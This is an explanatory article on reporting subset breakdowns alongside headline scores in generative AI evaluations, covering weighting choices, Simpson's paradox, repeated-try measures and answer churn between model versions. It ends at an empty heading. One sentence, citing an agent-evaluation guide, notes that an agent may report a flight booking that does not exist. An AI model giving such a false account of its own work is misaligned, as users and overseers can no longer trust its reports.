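# Reporting breakdowns as well as headline scores in evaluations of generative AI systems

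## Scores, subsets and evaluation reports

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, computer code or, for AI agents, chains of actions with tools such as a web browser. To test a system, evaluators give it a set of inputs, score its outputs and usually condense the scores into one number, such as the share of questions it answered correctly. Developers often cite a system's number on a well-known test when they announce it, and leaderboards rank systems by such numbers. A breakdown gives the score separately for parts of the test, such as each language or subject, so that readers can see where the system succeeds and where it fails.

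### The steps of an evaluation

An item is one test question, prompt or task. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. Usage varies. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks that many researchers would call a benchmark.

In an invented example, a railway company wants to test an assistant that answers passengers' questions. Its benchmark has 400 items, 300 in English and 100 in Portuguese. One English item reads: "My train arrived 75 minutes late and my ticket cost €40. How much can I claim back?" The prompt also contains the company's rule, which grants a quarter of the fare for a delay of one to two hours and half the fare for a longer delay, so the right answer is €10.

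The evaluators' software sends this prompt to the model and stores the reply. The model's settings can change the result, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to record them, along with the model's version and the wording of the prompt. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. Suppose the model replies, "You can claim €10, a quarter of your fare."

The simplest scoring method is exact match, in which software compares the reply with a stored answer, here "10". The model's sentence would fail that comparison although it is right, so evaluators either tell the model to reply with the number alone or write a small program that extracts the amount from the sentence. Programs can also score computer code by running it against tests, and score an agent by inspecting what it has changed. If the railway's assistant could file the claim itself, the program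 would look for a €10 claim in the company's database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript (the full record of what an agent wrote and did) from the outcome because an agent may report a flight booking that does not exist.

It is harder to write a program that checks whether the reply is clear or polite. Human raters can judge this, and Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the standard for checking other methods, though a slow and expensive one. Many evaluators therefore use a judge model, a second language model that marks each answer against a rubric (a written scale with explicit criteria for every mark). A judge model can mark thousands of free-form answers, but it may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare its marks with human ones on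 a representative sample.

Because replies vary, evaluators often put the same item to the model several times. Three tries at the refund question might leave this record (invented):

| Try | Reply, shortened | Amount the program found | Correct amount (0 or 1) | Clarity, from a judge model (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You can claim €10, a quarter of your fare." | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | "You can claim half your fare, €20." | 20 | 0 | 4 |
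| 3 | "€10", after four paragraphs on the history of the rule | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The evaluators still have to turn three tries into one score for the item. If two of the three are correct, the mean gives a correctness score of two thirds. A majority rule gives 1, as does a rule requiring only one success, while a rule requiring success every time gives 0. Anthropic recommends requiring one success where the user needs only one working solution, and success every time for agents that serve customers. These two rules can give very different scores. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

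Finally, the evaluators average the 400 item scores. If the result is 82%, that becomes the headline score, the single number the company uses to announce the evaluation or rank the assistant against others. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two readings of such a score, accuracy on the fixed benchmark and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The railway company presumably cares about the latter, since its passengers will also ask questions that are not among the 400.

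### Subsets and item-level data

A subset is a group of items that share a stated feature, such as language, topic or difficulty. The refund question belongs to several subsets at once, among them the English items, the items about refunds and the items that need arithmetic. Suppose the assistant scores 90% on the English items and 58% on the Portuguese ones. These two figures are disaggregated results, meaning scores given separately for each subset, and they account for the headline exactly:

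(300 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.58) / 400 = 0.82

An aggregate score is any number that combines the scores of many items, so the 82% and the 58% are both aggregate scores. A subset score is still an average, and the Portuguese items may include both easy questions about timetables and hard ones about refunds.

Every aggregate score is computed from item-level data, which record each item, each answer and the score that answer received. The table of three tries is part of such a record. NAAIMES calls summary statistics useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own, and tells evaluators to keep the full logs, including those of any judge model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that a science of AI evaluation requires item-level data. They compare publishing only aggregate scores to publishing a single exam average without the evidence that would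 show whether the questions worked.

Jiang and colleagues took the results of 66 models on 567 items from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. For each item, they checked how models' scores on it related to their scores on all the others. Models that do well on the other items should do better on a good item, but on some items they did worse, which is a warning sign of ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. Those items could not have been found from the 66 models' average scores. Anyone with item-level data can also compute breakdowns that the original evaluators never thought of, which is impossible with only the headline score. Jiang and colleagues have gathered more than 225,000 items and 8 million scored responses in a public repository, OpenEval.

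### What sets generative systems apart

Breakdowns are useful for any machine-learning system, but they are harder to produce and more necessary for generative systems. A program that sorts photographs into "smiling" and "not smiling" has only two possible answers, one of them right, whereas a request for a summary or a piece of code has many acceptable answers, and the scoring rule may not cover them all. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which its model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the user than the test's designers had planned, but the scoring rule marked it as a failure. A zero in the item-level data can therefore be the result of a faulty item.

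Generative systems also give different answers to the same input. The main reason is randomness in the choice of words, but NAAIMES warns that variation persists even at temperature zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests. The effect on single items can be large. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, the overall quality index for one agent configuration averaged 67.28 on a 100-point scale over five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of the 32 test points behind that index, 15 passed a formal check in every run, one failed in every run and the other 16 varied between runs. The researchers had picked a model of middling ability to expose such variation, so half is probably a high share. But in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests models that work with a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 answered the same 200 questions four times and was consistently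 right or consistently wrong on only 41% of them.

One answer can also earn several scores. In the table, the third reply gives the right amount but is unclear, while the second reads well but gives the wrong amount. Anthropic gives the example of a support conversation that might be scored on whether the agent resolved the problem, took fewer than ten turns and used an appropriate tone. An evaluator who wants one score per item must either compare a weighted total of these scores with a threshold or require the agent to pass on all of them. Either way, some averaging or filtering happens within each item before anyone averages across items.

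The widest difference lies in the range of uses. A spam filter has a natural test set, namely the mail that arrives at it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that developers often design generative systems to be open-ended, with a deliberately versatile range of uses, and conclude that no evaluation can be "one size fits all". The same chatbot may draft letters for one person and check medical information for another, in different languages. No single mix of inputs is the natural one, and the headline score depends on the mix. If the railway's assistant moved to a route where three quarters of the questions came in Portuguese, the same subset scores would produce a total of 66% instead of 82%:

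0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.66

The assistant would be no worse than before. A company could work out the new total from the two subset scores, but not from the 82% alone.

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices that evaluators make: the setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the scoring method. The paper applies the list to three evaluations of whether AI could help someone create a biological threat. RAND and OpenAI had human subjects work with a system over many exchanges, while Google DeepMind's evaluators wrote single prompts designed to draw out problematic replies. All three used human experts as scorers, but each used a different kind of metric, so a reader could not rank the systems by comparing the three results.

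### Model cards and results by group

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, strongly influenced the practice of reporting machine-learning results by group. It followed a series of failures discovered only after systems were in use, including the high error rates of commercial face-analysis systems on darker-skinned women. People in other fields had already recognised the need to account for differences between groups. Car-safety engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender.

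A model card is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for it: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under "factors", the developer lists whatever might change the model's performance, including groups of people, instruments such as the type of camera, and environments such as poor light. The quantitative analyses give results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. A confidence interval is a range around a measured score that shows how far chance in the sample could have moved it.

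The case for reporting results by combinations of attributes, such as race and gender together, came from law as much as from statistics. In a 1976 lawsuit, Emma DeGraffenreid and others alleged that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The court reasoned that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs, so separate tables by gender and by race would both have looked acceptable.

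Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example card for a smile detector tested on photographs of celebrities. The detector missed smiles more often in men as a whole (a higher false negative rate). Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, meaning that a larger share of the detector's "smiling" verdicts were wrong. This showed up only when results were broken down by age and gender together. The researchers list as a caveat that the photographs had no labels for skin type, a known source of error, so the breakdown could not cover it.

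*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, a 2021 poster by Solon Barocas and colleagues, defines a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports performance separately for different groups of people. For generative systems, the term now often also covers breakdowns by any feature of the input, such as the topic of a question or the length of a document.

### The evaluation report

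An evaluation report is generally a document that states what the evaluators tested, how they tested it, what they found and what the limitations were. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) gave the term a more demanding meaning in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. Writing about text generation, chiefly translation and summarisation, they argued that researchers had methods for picking the best model but few for describing how good that model was. They also doubted that a single number could describe a model's quality. In one set of summaries, human ratings of the language barely correlated with ratings of how well the summary covered its source.

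They proposed that developers carry out a "model audit", a search for the inputs that break a model, and publish the findings inside the model card. Their sketch of the resulting report has these parts:

- Scores on several datasets and by several metrics, together with a well-documented human evaluation.
- The model's outputs, the scores and the human assessments, all in a form that others can download and analyse again with better metrics.
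- The most current version of each dataset, with an up-to-date data card, which describes how people collected the data and what its limits are.
- Counts of specific error types, such as grammatical mistakes and hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination distorts the source (a former candidate for mayor of London becomes a former mayor), and an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain.
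- Audit results for particular types of input. In their illustration the model copes fairly well with spelling mistakes and scanning errors, but fails on unfamiliar topics and on texts from a later period than its training data.

Unlike the breakdowns in a model card, which compare groups that may differ in many ways, the audit is meant to be causal. It alters one property of the inputs, for instance by introducing spelling mistakes, and measures how the scores change. Gehrmann and colleagues give an example of how to report the result: when the model summarises news from the same source but about COVID-19, quality is expected to drop by 20±5% on a named metric. Their long-term aim was a performance guarantee, so that users would know what to expect for a given input.

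They conceded that a perfect evaluation is out of reach, but argued that the report need not take much extra effort because shared tools for metrics and documentation already existed. Few of the 66 recent papers they checked came close to what they asked for. The proposal suits summarisers better than general chatbots, which often have no source text against which to count intrinsic and extrinsic errors. The survey also left out dialogue systems. A fixed list of parts does not guarantee an honest report either, and Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that the usefulness of a model card depends on the integrity of the people who write it.

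## What an average discards

Most headline scores are weighted averages. Suppose evaluators sort the items of a benchmark into subsets that do not overlap. Subset k has the score sₖ and the weight wₖ, the weights add up to 1, and the aggregate score S is

S = Σ wₖsₖ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

An item-weighted average (micro-average) counts every item equally, so a subset's weight is its share of the items. A subset-weighted average (macro-average) counts every subset equally, so if there are ten subsets, each has a weight of 1/10. Evaluators can also choose weights for other reasons. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) sorted their questions into classes weighted from 1 to 5 by clinical severity.

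### One total, many sets of subset scores

A reader who knows the total and the weights has one equation with as many unknowns as there are subsets, so very different subset scores can give the same total. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* gives an example with a test set of 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every item in group A right and every item in group B wrong, so its accuracy is 90% and the gap between the groups is 100 points. The first row below shows this example, and the other rows show invented systems with the same total.

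| Right in group A (of 90) | Right in group B (of 10) | Score on A | Score on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 85 | 5 | 94.4% | 50% | 90% |
| 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80 | 10 | 88.9% | 100% | 90% |

The score on group B can be anything from 0 to 100%, while the score on group A cannot fall below 88.9%. In general, a subset with weight w must score at least

(S − (1 − w)) / w

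and it scores exactly that if the system gets everything else right. When the result is zero or less, the total is compatible with complete failure on the subset. A total of 90% therefore guarantees nothing about any subset that carries a tenth of the weight or less. If groups A and B each made up half of the items, the same total would guarantee at least 80% on both. So a headline score constrains small subsets, such as the less common languages in a benchmark, least of all.

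Ties of this kind occur in practice. Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, present CALAMITA, a benchmark of Italian to which more than 80 people contributed. In one of its tasks, MACID, the model sees four sentences about similar actions and has to find the one that describes a different action. Pressing a button and pressing a piece of wood, for example, are different actions with the same verb. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and ANITA-8B, a version of it with extra training in Italian, both answered 43 of the 100 items correctly. The larger Llama 3.1 70B answered 58. The items fall into six subsets according to the verbs in the four sentences:

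| Verbs in the four sentences | Items | Llama 3.1 8B | ANITA-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different verbs | 7 | 57% | 57% | 86% |
| Three verbs | 16 | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| Two verbs, two sentences each | 9 | 67% | 44% | 56% |
| Two verbs, and only the odd one out has its own | 21 | 67% | 62% | 90% |
| Two verbs, and the odd one out shares its verb with two others | 23 | 22% | 30% | 22% |
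| The same verb throughout | 24 | 29% | 33% | 63% |
| All items | 100 | 43% | 43% | 58% |

The two tied models differ by only one or two items per subset, so chance could explain the differences. In the last column, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 90% of the time when that sentence had a verb of its own, but only 22% of the time when the unusual verb was in one of the other sentences, where random guessing would give 25%. This is what one would expect from a model that goes by the verb rather than the action, and it can't be seen in the total of 58%.

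Two models with nearly equal totals may also swap ranks if the test changes. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the total as an equally weighted sum. It proves that when two totals differ by less than a certain threshold, the scores are compatible with underlying abilities that would reverse the ranking on a different set of benchmarks. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

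### Two averages, two rankings

The choice of weights can decide which model wins. In this invented benchmark, 900 items are in English and 100 in Swahili:

| | English (900 items) | Swahili (100 items) | Item-weighted average | Subset-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 74.5% | 72.5% |

Model A leads by 1.5 points if every item counts equally, and model B leads by 12.5 points if both languages count equally. The models tie when Swahili's weight is one seventh, or about 14%, and B leads at any higher weight. Swahili's weight in the item-weighted average is 10%, perhaps only because the benchmark's creators could not find more Swahili questions.

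The right average depends on the purpose. As with the railway's assistant, the item-weighted average predicts future performance only if questions arrive in roughly the benchmark's proportions. A company that expects a third of its questions in Swahili should give Swahili a weight of one third, which puts model B ahead, 73.3% to 66.7%. The subset-weighted average suits someone who wants to know how well a model handles a typical language, but it counts each Swahili item as much as nine English ones, so the result depends heavily on only 100 answers.

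The ranking also depends on where the evaluators draw the boundaries between subsets. Suppose they divide the English items into seven school subjects, with each model scoring the same on every subject as it did on English overall, and keep the Swahili items as one subset. Swahili is now one of eight subsets, so its weight drops to 12.5%, and model A leads again, by 75.0% to 74.4%. An evaluator who wanted model A to win could get this result without changing any of the data.

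Both kinds of average are common. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, averages accuracies by subject, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). Nissim and colleagues also weight every subtask equally when they combine CALAMITA's results. Weighting by item would make little sense there, because one part of the benchmark has 108,761 multiple-choice questions and would count more than a thousand times as much as MACID.

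The choice of weighting often makes little difference. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks, averages first within 13 biological categories and then across them, because one category alone has 30 tasks. A simple average over all 100 tasks ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988 (1 would mean the same order). In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models predicted the verdicts of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and weighting the verdicts equally or by frequency made no meaningful difference to performance.

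This follows from the formula. A model's item-weighted average exceeds its subset-weighted average when the model does better on large subsets than on small ones. If all models share this tendency to the same degree, their scores shift by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when models differ in this tendency, as do A and B, whose two averages are 16 and 2 points apart, respectively. Anyone with the subset scores can check this. Even in *GENEB*, the models used outside their own domain were more sensitive to the weighting than the rest.

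The weights in an average can also hide the fact that a model has learned nothing useful. CALAMITA's VERYFIT test asks models whether statements, mostly about Italian politics and society, are true or false. ANITA-8B answered "false" to 2,013 of 2,021 statements, while MINERVA-7B answered "true" to 2,020. By plain accuracy, ANITA came last of four models with 40.8%, and MINERVA, at 59.2%, was practically level with the leader. Nissim and colleagues also computed an accuracy that corrects for the unequal numbers of true and false statements. By that measure, ANITA came first with 59.0% and MINERVA last with 40.9%. Separate scores for the true and the false statements would have revealed the problem, because each model gets close to 100% on one kind and close to 0% on the other.

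### Simpson's paradox

In the English and Swahili example, each model leads in one language. A model can even lead in every subset and still have the lower overall score. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups reverses or disappears when the groups are combined. The statistician Edward Simpson described it in 1951, and Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects about fifty years earlier. In a well-known comparison of two kidney stone treatments, one had the higher success rate for both small and large stones but the lower rate overall, because doctors had used it mainly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

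The paradox cannot arise if all models answer the same items and the evaluator uses the same weights for all of them. The difference between the totals of models B and A is then

S(B) − S(A) = Σ wₖ (sₖ(B) − sₖ(A))

If B is ahead on every subset, every term in the sum is positive, and so is the total difference. A reversal needs weights that differ between the models. This happens, for instance, when each model's score covers only the questions it attempts, as in this invented case:

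| | Easy items | Hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% of 900 | 30% of 100 | 75% of 1,000 |
| Model B | 90% of 100 | 40% of 900 | 45% of 1,000 |

Model B is ten points better on both the easy and the hard items, yet its total is 30 points lower because it attempted mostly hard ones. Comparing the models on a common mix of items removes this effect. With A's mix of nine easy items to one hard item, B would score 85% and A 75%. With B's mix, B would score 45% and A 35%. This calculation assumes that the questions a model skipped resemble those it attempted at the same level of difficulty, which is doubtful if models skip questions they are likely to get wrong. It is safer to have every model answer every item.

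The mix of questions can also differ without anyone skipping questions. If two companies each publish their assistant's success rate on their own customers' requests, the two rates cover different mixes, and the company whose customers ask harder questions will look worse.

Sometimes the total is a better guide than the breakdown. Suppose that both models answered the same 1,000 questions, and that the two columns of the table stand for "answered after a web search" and "answered from memory". Each model chooses when to search. Model B is still ahead in both columns, but model A did better, with 750 correct answers to model B's 450, because it searched far more often and searching helped. The breakdown is misleading here because each model's own choices determined which questions fell in each column. To compare models, evaluators should define subsets by features of the item, such as its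 language or topic. Subsets defined by features of the answer, such as its length or the tools used, can help explain a result but do not give a fair comparison.

Some researchers use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but the results broken down by context showed significantly worse behaviour in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. However, it can happen without different mixes of items, because a gain in one kind of context can cancel a loss in another in the pooled figure. Such cancellation is probably the more common problem in evaluations where every model answers the same items.

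### Combining scores that measure different things

The subset scores so far have all been the same kind of number, usually the share of items answered correctly, but totals across several tasks often combine different kinds. For example, of CALAMITA's 15 machine-translation subtasks, eight are scored on overlap with a human translation (BLEU) and seven on handling gender-neutral language, using several metrics. A BLEU score of 0.40 does not mean the same thing as an accuracy of 0.40.

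Nissim and colleagues therefore averaged the scores in two ways. One is the plain mean. For the other, they first rescaled the scores within each subtask, so that the best of the four models gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the others fall in between in proportion. They report that the two averages diverge for machine translation, and take this as a sign that a model can have high average scores without leading consistently. The published subtask scores give these averages:

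| Model | Plain mean | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 55% |
| MINERVA-7B | 40% | 43% |
| ANITA-8B | 39% | 24% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. MINERVA and ANITA are almost level by the plain mean and 20 points apart after rescaling. Neither figure describes them well, because MINERVA is about nine points better on the eight translation scores and ANITA is about nine points better on the seven gender-neutral ones. These differences nearly cancel out in the plain mean. After rescaling, ANITA falls well behind because it came last on all eight translation scores, sometimes narrowly, and each last place counts as zero.

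The researchers also acknowledge that a model's rescaled score depends on which other models are included. If ANITA were left out, MINERVA's rescaled mean would drop from 43% to 21%, even though its translations would be the same. Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. In one subtask, the four models scored between 56% and 61%, but the largest model received a zero because it came last. The team chose to report results by ability rather than give a single total for the whole benchmark.

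Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found worse mismatches in cybersecurity. They ran ten models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. One problem was that similar tasks used different scoring rules. When a model has to identify the group behind an attack, CTI-Bench offers a strict rule that requires the exact name and a lenient rule that also accepts aliases and related groups, while AthenaBench has only a strict rule. The resulting scores for the same model differed by up to 70 points, with a median difference of 33.5. For predicting the severity of software vulnerabilities, CTI-Bench reports the average error, where lower is better, and AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, where higher is better. Averaging the two raw numbers would reward errors on CTI-Bench and penalise them on AthenaBench.

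The other problem was that tasks differed in which questions they counted. In one CTI-Bench task, models identify the type of weakness behind a vulnerability, and the scoring program leaves out any answer it cannot read. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so its official score was 100%, but over all 1,000 questions it would have been 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 9.5% on another benchmark, SecEval, which makes it look 90.5 percentage points better at the CTI-Bench task. A simple average of the two scores would be about 55%, which does not reflect its performance on either benchmark.

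Berriche and colleagues reran both tests with uniform prompts, settings and scoring, and counted every question. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on the CTI-Bench task and 78.3% on SecEval, reversing the earlier ranking of the two scores. Because the second run changed several things at once, only the drop from 100% to 0.2%, which used the same stored answers, measures the effect of leaving questions out. The team warns that its failure rates apply to the cybersecurity benchmarks it studied, but the same error could occur wherever software has to extract an answer from free text. It is easy to prevent by stating how many items each percentage covers.

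### Summaries that keep some of the variation

A report that gives a breakdown may still need a short summary. Several alternatives to the average keep some information about how subsets differ. The table applies them to TERMITE, the part of CALAMITA in which models translate Italian questions into database queries. TERMITE covers ten databases with roughly 20 questions each.

| Model | Total | Lowest database score | Highest minus lowest | Lowest divided by highest | 20th percentile |
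|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.6% | 25.0% | 47.7 points | 0.34 | 26.1% |
| ANITA-8B | 37.6% | 11.1% | 47.7 points | 0.19 | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 15.0% | 48.6 points | 0.24 | 22.2% |
| MINERVA-7B | 4.0% | 0.0% | 15.8 points | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The lowest subset score shows how badly a system could serve a user who needs its weakest area. Ranking by this score reverses the order of ANITA and Llama 3.1 8B in the table. But the score depends on a single small subset. ANITA's 11.1% comes from two correct answers out of 18, and one more would have raised it to 16.7%. The lowest score also tends to fall as evaluators add subsets, because it becomes more likely that the system will do badly on one of them by chance.

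The gap between a system's best and worst subsets can be reported as a difference or a ratio. The difference is 47.7 points for both Llama 3.1 70B, whose scores run from 25.0% to 72.7%, and ANITA, whose scores run from 11.1% to 58.8%. The ratio of worst to best score is lower for ANITA, because the same difference is proportionally larger when scores are low. Neither measure shows how good a system is. MINERVA has by far the smallest difference because it fails almost everywhere. A ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or errors. If a system scores 98% on one language and 96% on another, the ratio of the success rates is 0.98, which looks nearly equal, but speakers of the second language meet twice as many errors.

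A lower quantile is the score below which a given share of the subsets fall. By the simplest rule, the 20th percentile of ten scores is the second lowest, which is 26.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. It depends less on one unlucky subset than the lowest score does, but for the same reason it can hide a severe failure. If Llama's score on its weakest database fell from 25% to zero, the 20th percentile would stay at 26.1%. With few subsets, the result also depends on the exact definition. A common alternative, which interpolates between neighbouring scores, gives 33.2% for the same ten scores. Lower quantiles are therefore more useful for benchmarks with dozens of subsets.

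The last alternative deals with variation between tries. Evaluators put each item to the system k times, keep the worst score and average these worst scores over the items. The refund question in the railway example received clarity marks of 5, 4 and 2, so its worst-of-three score is 2, while its mean is 3.7. If answers are marked right or wrong, the result is the share of items that the system gets right all k times. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced this version under the name pass^k. When an agent has attempted an item more than k times, the estimate for that item is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 50%.

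Two systems with the same average can differ widely in how consistently they solve tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half averages 50%, as does an agent that solves every task half of the time. If a task counts as solved only when all five tries succeed, the first agent still scores 50%, but the second scores about 3%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average try, but only 15.5% on all of five tries. For an agent built on Devstral-2, the figures were 63.5% and 49.1%. If every task had been equally hard for the first agent, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them on all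 five tries. Much of its success must therefore come from tasks that it solves quite reliably, which readers could not tell from the 34.4% average alone.

In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies the same idea to graded answers. It has 5,000 health conversations, with scoring criteria written by physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third.

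The result depends strongly on k, so a score can't be interpreted without it. On competition mathematics, one version of the model Qwen3.5-9B in *CARM* (2026) scored 70.4% on an average try, 55.3% when four tries all had to be right and 44.4% when sixteen did. The measure also requires k times as many runs, and it distinguishes poorly between models on hard tasks because successes are rare. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gave agents 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks, notes this limit. *CARM* cautions against treating the measure as a test of reliability on unusual or hostile inputs, since every try uses the same prompt.

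This measure is also an average over items, so it can hide differences between subsets just as the ordinary average does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that the total does not show how results on individual tasks change between settings, and compares the settings task by task instead. Evaluators can also break the measure down like any other score. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, sorts its tasks into groups labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". In the "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three tries, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, did so on 11% of tasks.

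## Changed answers behind a similar total

Developers and their customers also use totals to compare a system with its own earlier version. Suppose the railway company updates its assistant, and the score on the 400 items rises from 82% to 83% (an invented case). Perhaps the assistant now answers four more questions correctly and is otherwise unchanged. But it may just as well have gained 24 items and lost 20. If G items went from wrong to right and L items from right to wrong, out of n items, then

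change in the total = (G − L) / n

The old version got 328 of 400 items right and the new one got 332. G, the number of items only the new version got right, is therefore 4 more than L, the number only the old version got right. The totals don't determine the sum of G and L, which researchers call churn. It could be anywhere from 4 to 140 items, and the two versions may have as few as 260 correct items in common.

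Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a loss a negative flip. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. They count losses as a share of the items that the old version got right, since only those can become losses. For the railway's assistant, 20 losses would be 5% of all items but 6.1% of the 328 that the old version got right.

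### Identical scores from compressed models

Compressing a model means storing its numbers with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Developers often claim that a compressed model is as good as the original because its accuracy changed by only a fraction of a percentage point. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected public item-by-item records for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in half of those, one model was right and the other wrong on more than 7% of the items.

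The most extreme case involved Baize-v2-7B, a small chat model, and 198 high-school geography questions from MMLU. The original and compressed versions each got 85 questions right, or 42.9%. But the compressed version lost 34 of the original's correct answers, or 40%, and gained 34 others, so the results changed on about a third of the questions. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, correctly found no evidence of a difference, because it only checks whether losses outnumber gains or the reverse. Singh cautions that exact ties are easier to get by chance on 198 items, and that this case comes from the older and noisier part of the records.

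Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12.0% of items and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Median churn was 4.8% for recent compressed models from one vendor and 13.7% for community-made ones from 2023, but in both groups churn was about five times the change in accuracy.

Gains and losses tend to cancel more completely when two models are more alike. Singh also compressed four models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested them on two benchmarks. Churn was 12.7 times the difference in accuracy in the typical comparison between the two methods, but only about four times in the typical comparison between a compressed model and its original. On 1,000 mathematical word problems, for example, the GPTQ and AWQ versions of one model scored 0.58 points apart, although 9.1% of the items were right only with GPTQ and 8.5% only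 with AWQ. Both methods use a small sample of text to calibrate the compression, and drawing a different sample reversed the ranking of the two methods in five of the eight comparisons.

### Noise and repeated tries

An obvious objection is that much of this churn is noise. Models often give different answers to the same question, and in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* the same model wavered between right and wrong on most of the items. Suppose that two versions each have the same probability p of getting an item right. If each version tries it once, the results will differ with probability

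2p(1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that one of two independent tries is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). This is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Comparing a single try before an update with a single try after it would therefore show many gains and losses even if the update had changed nothing.

Repeating each item many times lets evaluators estimate p for each version and compare the estimates. If two versions have the same p and each gets k tries, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(2p(1 − p)/k). When p is 0.5, this is 22 percentage points with ten tries and 10 points with fifty.

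Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The study tested for change with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to check whether a patient's score has moved by more than the questionnaire's imprecision would explain. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, with 11.0% of the items reliably improved and 10.3% reliably worse. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5, with 15.3% improved and 12.7% worse.

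These figures probably include a good deal of noise. The index used one threshold for all items, and a shift of two correct answers in ten was enough to pass it. An item that both versions get right half of the time would show such a shift in about half of all comparisons. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many "reliable" changes chance can produce. The Llama pair's 321 gains and 270 losses both exceeded 229, the upper end of the chance results. The Qwen pair's 306 gains only just exceeded the chance level of 299, and its 254 losses did not. Items near 0% can only rise and items near 100% can only fall, so some movement in both directions is to be expected. Cacioli argues that this would affect all subjects alike, whereas the Llama update lost ground in physics and the Qwen update in law.

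### Three versions of GPT

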